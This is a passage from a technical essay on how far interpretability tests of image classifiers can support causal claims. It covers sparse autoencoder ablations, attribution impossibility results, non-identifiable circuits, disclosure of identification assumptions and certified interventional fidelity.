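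An autoencoder with a small total error can also reconstruct the image content poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an autoencoder for a vision model that left only 1.3% of the overall variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance in the image content. A single direction accounted for 96% of the overall variance, so reproducing it was enough to make the total error small.

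Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts also learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired each feature with its closest match in another autoencoder, switched off each one separately and compared the changes in the output of two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP:

error = (sum of |second change − first change|²) / (sum of |first change|²)

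A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which is the error when the second change has the same direction as the first but is half as large. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions. Many features therefore recur, but an effect found with a single autoencoder may not recur with another. For zebras and lionfish, the analyst should repeat the test with several autoencoders and report how often both logits fall.

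### Edits outside the normal range

Amplifying a feature is riskier than switching it off, because the new activations may be stronger than any real photograph produces. When Gu and colleagues pushed activations directly along the gradient for a target feature, the generated images collapsed at fairly low strengths and the feature stopped responding properly. Combining directions from a sparse autoencoder allowed stronger edits.

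An edit can also appear to have no effect because a later step hides its effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which steering a feature the wrong way pushed the output below zero. The model replaces negative outputs with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. An analyst can reduce these risks by changing the feature in small steps and keeping its strength within the range that occurs in real photographs.

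FaCT avoids the reconstruction problem because its later layers use the reconstruction itself. But its contributions explain only FaCT. A FaCT model trained on the same scans as a hospital's existing ResNet-50 might reach the same diagnoses from different concepts. Replacing the ResNet-50 with FaCT would make future predictions easier to trace, but it would not explain the ones the hospital has already acted on.

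Switching off an internal feature supports the claim that two classes share it if doing so lowers both classes' logits more than switching off a control feature of matched strength does, and if the result recurs with separately trained autoencoders.

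## What the tests can and cannot show about mechanisms

A network's mechanism is the series of internal steps by which it turns an image into a prediction. An analyst who knew the mechanism could work out what the network would do with untested photographs and which part to change to alter its behavior. Of the eight kinds of test in the table, only the last changes anything inside the network.

| Test | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Control | Strongest claim supported |
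|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | Pixels, set to zero | ResNet-50's labels | Other orders of removal; a transformer with tokens deleted | Black patches change labels largely regardless of what they cover |
| Sufficient input subsets | All but a few pixels, set to zero | Confidence in the original label | The same number of random pixels | The visible pixels are enough for the label on that background |
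| Editing by hand | Objects erased, faces altered | Scores before and after | None | Those edits changed the output for those pictures |
| Concept links | Nothing | Similarity of activations, and TCAV scores | Random images, for the TCAV scores | GoogLeNet represents some zebra and lionfish patches alike |
| Pasted patches from activation atlases | A patch added to each photograph | Share of labels that became the target class | Patches of random noise | The patch's content can push the network towards the target class |
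| Gradual edits | Fur colour, in small steps | Slope of the output | An unbiased network given the same pictures | The biased networks respond more strongly to these edits |
| OCCAM | Named objects, removed and inpainted | Fall in the probability of the original label | No control removals | The edits lower the network's confidence |
| Switching off aircraft features | One feature of a sparse autoencoder | Logit of the correct class | Random features, mostly inactive | The features have a small effect on the logit |

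The claims in the last column describe the effect of a change or, for concept links, a resemblance between activations. None of them describes a step of the computation. How much can be concluded from each test depends more on its control than on the number of photographs. OCCAM used 15,380 photographs per network, but that number cannot make up for its lack of control removals. In the fur experiment, the unbiased network helps to rule out faults in the edited pictures as an explanation for the result.

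### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Better controls would strengthen many of these claims, but some questions need a different kind of evidence. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one. For example, sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices.

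| Level | Quantity | Pearl's example | Similar claim about a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y given x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | The network represents zebra and lionfish patches alike |
| Intervention | P(y given do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | Blacking out half of each photograph changes most labels |
| Counterfactual | P(y under x, given that x′ and y′ happened) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Without the snow, this photograph would not have received the label "wolf" |

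Concept links belong to the level of association because nobody changes anything to find them. A TCAV score goes slightly further because it estimates the effect of shifting the activations, though only by a tiny amount. Pixel removal is an intervention, but its average effect over many photographs does not establish whether a counterfactual claim about one of them is true.

An average can even hide an effect completely. *Null importance* (2026) defines the causal relevance of a feature as the largest difference that setting it to one value instead of another can make to the distribution of outputs. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" if it has either snow or an animal facing left, but not both, and half of the animals face left. The classifier will label half of the photographs "wolf" whether an experimenter adds snow to all of them or removes it from all of them. The causal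 relevance of snow is therefore zero by this definition, although adding snow to a photograph without it, or removing it from one that has it, always changes the label.

### Rerunning the classifier on the same photograph

With a trained classifier, we can observe both sides of a counterfactual. An analyst can run the original photograph, black out the snow, run it again and see both outcomes for the same case. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that such a network contains no randomness of its own, so the same input and intervention always produce the same output. In medicine, as Pearl points out, we cannot rerun an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have done without it.

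Joshi and colleagues warn that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable when nobody has observed the intervention. They also argue that a claim of necessity requires a model that specifies what stays fixed. For pixel edits, the network is that model, all other pixels stay fixed, and the analyst can carry out the intervention. The warning therefore hardly applies to a claim about specific pixels in a specific photograph.

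The analyst doesn't need to know how snow, wolves and light affect one another in the world either. Janzing and colleagues show that the effect of setting some inputs by hand is

average output after setting the chosen inputs = average of f(chosen values, other inputs)

where f is the classifier and the other inputs vary as they normally do. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs determine the output.

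Asking what the network would have output if it had not snowed that day is a different question. The classifier still produces an exact output for any picture, but the analyst has to decide which picture to use, and without snow the wolf might not even have been in the same place.

Pan and Bareinboim describe how to find the range of answers that the data allow, by taking the lowest and highest values among all causal models that fit both the data and a given causal diagram. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of young people and 60% of old people have grey hair, and that age alone causes the difference. What share of the young people without grey hair would have it if they were old? Out of 100 people, 20 would have grey hair when young and 60 when old. If all 20 kept it, 40 of the other 80 would turn grey, which is 50%. If none of the 20 kept it, 60 of the 80 would turn grey, which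 is 75%. Any answer between 50% and 75% fits the data.

If we assume that ageing never reverses grey hair, the answer is exactly 50%. That assumption comes from what we know about people, not from the photographs, and it still doesn't determine which 40 of the 80 faces an image editor should give grey hair. If a classifier's estimate of age depends on hair colour, its response to "the same person, but older" will depend on that choice.

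### Why attribution scores can fail to predict small changes

Even for questions only about pixels, a removal test shows how the model responds to one particular change, usually a large one. Attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which give each input feature a score, have the same limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examined whether these scores show how a model behaves near the original input.

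They treat the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output stays constant when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its original value. The alternative is that the output varies significantly. The analyst looks only at the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two probabilities measure how well this works:

specificity = probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true

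sensitivity = probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false

A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. An analyst who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two add up to 1 for any rate of random rejection.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, as both SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline images, such as a black one. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For every such method, and every rule for interpreting its scores,

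specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The result assumes that the model could be any piecewise linear function (one made of straight segments), which many ordinary networks can represent. The analyst therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. The scores don't necessarily mislead for every network, but for each model a rule gets right, there is an equally simple model that it gets wrong.

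Suppose a function has a single input x, the brightness of one region, where 0 is black and 1 is the region's value in the photograph. With a black baseline, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Setting the region to zero measures the same difference.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Output at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
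| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.9 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.08 |
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.09 |

Both f and g rise by 1 between black and full brightness, so zeroing the region gives the same result for both. But slightly dimming the region lowers f, raises g, and has no effect on min(1, 2x), which also has an attribution of 1. For x − x², the attribution is 0, yet the output changes as soon as the region gets darker. So an attribution of 0 doesn't show that a network ignores a feature, and a positive attribution doesn't show that slightly more of the feature would raise the output.

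For models with many inputs, such as real classifiers, the proof constructs examples that behave in any chosen way near the image and still receive any chosen attribution. This is possible because attributions also depend on the model's outputs far from the image, which can change without affecting its behavior nearby.

Bilodeau and colleagues also repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy on real data, including CIFAR-10, and tested the methods on them. They used the scores to judge whether a network's output was rising or falling in a feature, and whether it was flat or varying, then compared these judgements with the network's actual behaviour. Specificity and sensitivity were close to those of random guessing, so the problem is not limited to functions built for a proof.

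An attribution of 1 for g still correctly describes the difference between a black region and the original one, which is what the score was designed to measure. Errors arise when an analyst uses the score to predict the effect of a small change, such as slightly less snow.

### Asking the model directly

For such predictions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs themselves. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the analyst wants to detect variation of size ε. They prove that there is a test using n runs of the model with a specificity of 1 and

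sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L · δ))^n

If L is 2, δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the sensitivity is 10% with one run, 65% with ten and 99% with 44. The specificity is 1 for any number of runs because a model that is constant in this range never gives a different output. L is rarely known for a large network, so the exact guarantee is hard to use. In practice, an analyst who wants to know how a classifier responds to dimmer stripes should test several levels of dimming, as in the gradual fur edits.

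These direct queries vary one feature at a time, so they can miss duplicated evidence. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related result about rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If two features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, ranking one above the other amounts to a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble, which makes the ranking more stable, but an analyst explaining a single classifier still has to vary both features in that classifier.

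### Different steps, identical outputs

Suppose an analyst could run a classifier on every possible image, including every edited version of every photograph. The mechanism might still be unclear, because two networks can give the same output for every input and compute it differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with two inputs:

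network A = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

network B = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

Network A subtracts 1 after its first unit has processed x1, and network B subtracts it before. If x1 is at least 1, the order does not affect the output. If x1 is less than 1, the subtractions leave nothing positive in either network, so both output 0. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both networks output 1, but the unit that receives x1 has an activation of 3 in network A and 2 in network B.

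Blacking out, blurring, inpainting and pasting all produce another image, and the two networks give the same output for every image, so no pixel test can distinguish them. This limit is stricter than the one for the two toy zebra logit formulas, which an analyst can tell apart by dimming the stripes.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give identical scores to networks with identical outputs. This makes sense for a method that divides credit among inputs, but it means we cannot tell from the scores which of those networks produced them. They acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

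Changing an activation can distinguish the networks, but only if the analyst chooses the right change. With x2 = 0, switching off the unit that receives x1 gives an output of 0 in both networks, while setting its activation to 1 gives 0 in network A and 1 in network B. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings that look alike and weigh the same, where it takes a magnet to tell which one is magnetised.

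### Many explanations of one small network

A quantity or explanation is identifiable if only one answer fits the evidence and the stated assumptions. Pixel tests cannot identify a mechanism because networks A and B would both pass them. Internal tests rule out some mechanisms but may still leave many.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that remain possible for a very small network. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and gave it two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation had to state which steps the network carries out and where each one happens.

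One search for circuits, which are parts of the network that can compute XOR on their own, found 85 that made no errors. A circuit can be described by matching each of its units to a simple logical step, such as "both inputs are 1". On average, about 536 such descriptions fitted each circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

In the other search, they started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for units that could hold the intermediate results. To check a match, they changed the units' activations and tested whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so passing every such test did not establish which algorithm the network used.

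Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of descriptions, but going beyond four tasks made no further significant difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

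These networks are tiny compared with GoogLeNet, and photographs may constrain a network more than two binary inputs do. The counts also depend on the criteria. Checking whether a circuit can compute XOR on its own tests only sufficiency, and several duplicate circuits in the same network could all pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every part an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since rejecting an explanation for having one more unit than another seems arbitrary.

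Switching off a stripe feature could show that a network's zebra and lionfish predictions both depend on it, but not how the later layers use it or whether another set of features would describe the network equally well.

### Stating the quantity and the assumptions

Several papers from 2026 propose that researchers should say more precisely what their tests estimate. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity that would answer their question, the interventions their claim covers, and the explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take about half of the claims to be stronger than the evidence. One reason was the use of verbs such as "encodes", which can suggest that a network uses information when a study has shown only that the information is present.

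Whether a result counts as an error can depend on what the method is meant to measure. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods because they assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the correct answer. Suppose a network judges whether the ground is snowy by subtracting the brightness of a grey wall from the brightness of the ground, to correct for the camera's exposure. The wall is equally bright on average with and without snow, so its brightness alone doesn't indicate whether there is snow. Assigning importance to the wall is therefore a mistake if the aim is to find which parts of a scene indicate snow, but it is correct if the aim is to find what the network uses, because changing the wall's brightness changes the output.

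Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from economics and ask for five disclosures. The macaw photograph from OCCAM, in which removing the feathers lowered the probability of "macaw" by 31 percentage points, shows how they might apply to an image test:

1. **Whether the claim is causal.** It is, since it states that the feathers raised the probability of "macaw" in this photograph.
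2. **The strategy.** The analyst compares the same photograph with and without feathers.
3. **The assumptions.** SAM 3 marked all the feathers and nothing else, and LaMa's fill is neutral.
4. **A test of at least one assumption.** The analyst fills the same gap with a second inpainting program.
5. **What happens if an assumption fails.** If the second program gives a drop of only 10 points, the effect depends heavily on the fill, and the figure of 31 cannot describe the feathers alone.

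Lin and Liu sum up their argument as "Validation is not identification." A high score on a test shows that an explanation fits the results, but other explanations may fit them too. They cite research in which changing a model's activations along an unrelated direction had the same effect as changing them along the direction that supposedly represented the feature.

An audit of ten papers on the internal workings of networks found that none had a section on such assumptions. Eight wholly or partly used a test score in place of a statement of assumptions. But the auditors chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such sections, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a section exists. They also often disagreed about what counted as a partial disclosure.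 The audits are weak evidence of how common the problem is, though the case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on them.

### Certified interventional fidelity

Asiaee's proposal, certified interventional fidelity (CIF), adds guarantees about sampling error. The analyst first specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then estimates the average of a score between 0 and 1 over both. For a pasted baseball, the inputs might be all photographs of grey whales, and the interventions every position and size of the ball, each equally likely. The score might be 1 if the label becomes "great white shark" and 0 otherwise.

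If the analyst decides on n tests in advance and draws them at random, the true average lies within the following distance of the observed one with probability 1 − α:

margin = √(log(2/α) / (2n))

For 1,000 tests and α = 0.05, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points. If 40% of the labels changed, the true rate is probably between 35.7% and 44.3%.

This guarantee does not hold if the analyst keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. CIF therefore offers margins that remain valid however often the analyst checks. The simplest version replaces α with 6α / (π²n²) after n tests. These values add up to α over all n, so the total risk of error is at most α. This more than doubles the margin after 1,000 tests, to 9.5 points. A more complex method, which takes advantage of results that vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

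CIF also lets analysts concentrate on interventions that seem likely to cause failures. They then weight each result by the intervention's intended probability divided by the probability with which they actually chose it. If half of the tests use a corner that should make up a quarter of them, each of those results gets a weight of one half. Analysts can therefore find failures faster without overestimating how common they are.

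The experiments used networks for handwritten digits and the language model GPT-2 Small. Some apparent differences between methods had too little statistical support, and the results depended on which interventions the claim covered. For images, a guarantee for blacking out 10% of the patches would not apply to blacking out 50%.

CIF makes an estimate more reliable but does not improve the edit. With enough photographs, an analyst could measure the effect of black squares on ResNet-50 very precisely and still not know how much of that effect comes from the missing content. The margins also apply to a single quantity, so an analyst who tries many edits must still correct for multiple tests.

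### When a test is useful without a mechanism

Some researchers doubt that a unique mechanism should be the goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how a team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges its work by measurable results on smaller tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a system. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

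For many uses of image tests, developers don't need to know which internal steps connect part of a picture to the label. For example, if pasting a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changes the label to "horse", they have enough reason to remove the tags from the training pictures and retrain the classifier. They can then check the result by pasting tags onto new pictures.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real task. A classifier might pass every test with pasted tags and still respond to a watermark that nobody tried. Evidence about the mechanism could help predict this, for example by showing that the same internal feature responds to both tags and watermarks. But testing with a more varied set of watermarks would check the prediction more directly, and the developers would need those tests even with a convincing account of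 the mechanism.

Knowing the internal steps matters more when someone plans to change the network itself. Networks A and B are interchangeable for anyone who only uses their outputs, but an engineer who fixes the activation of the unit that receives x1 at 1 will get different results from them. No test on images could have revealed this difference in advance.
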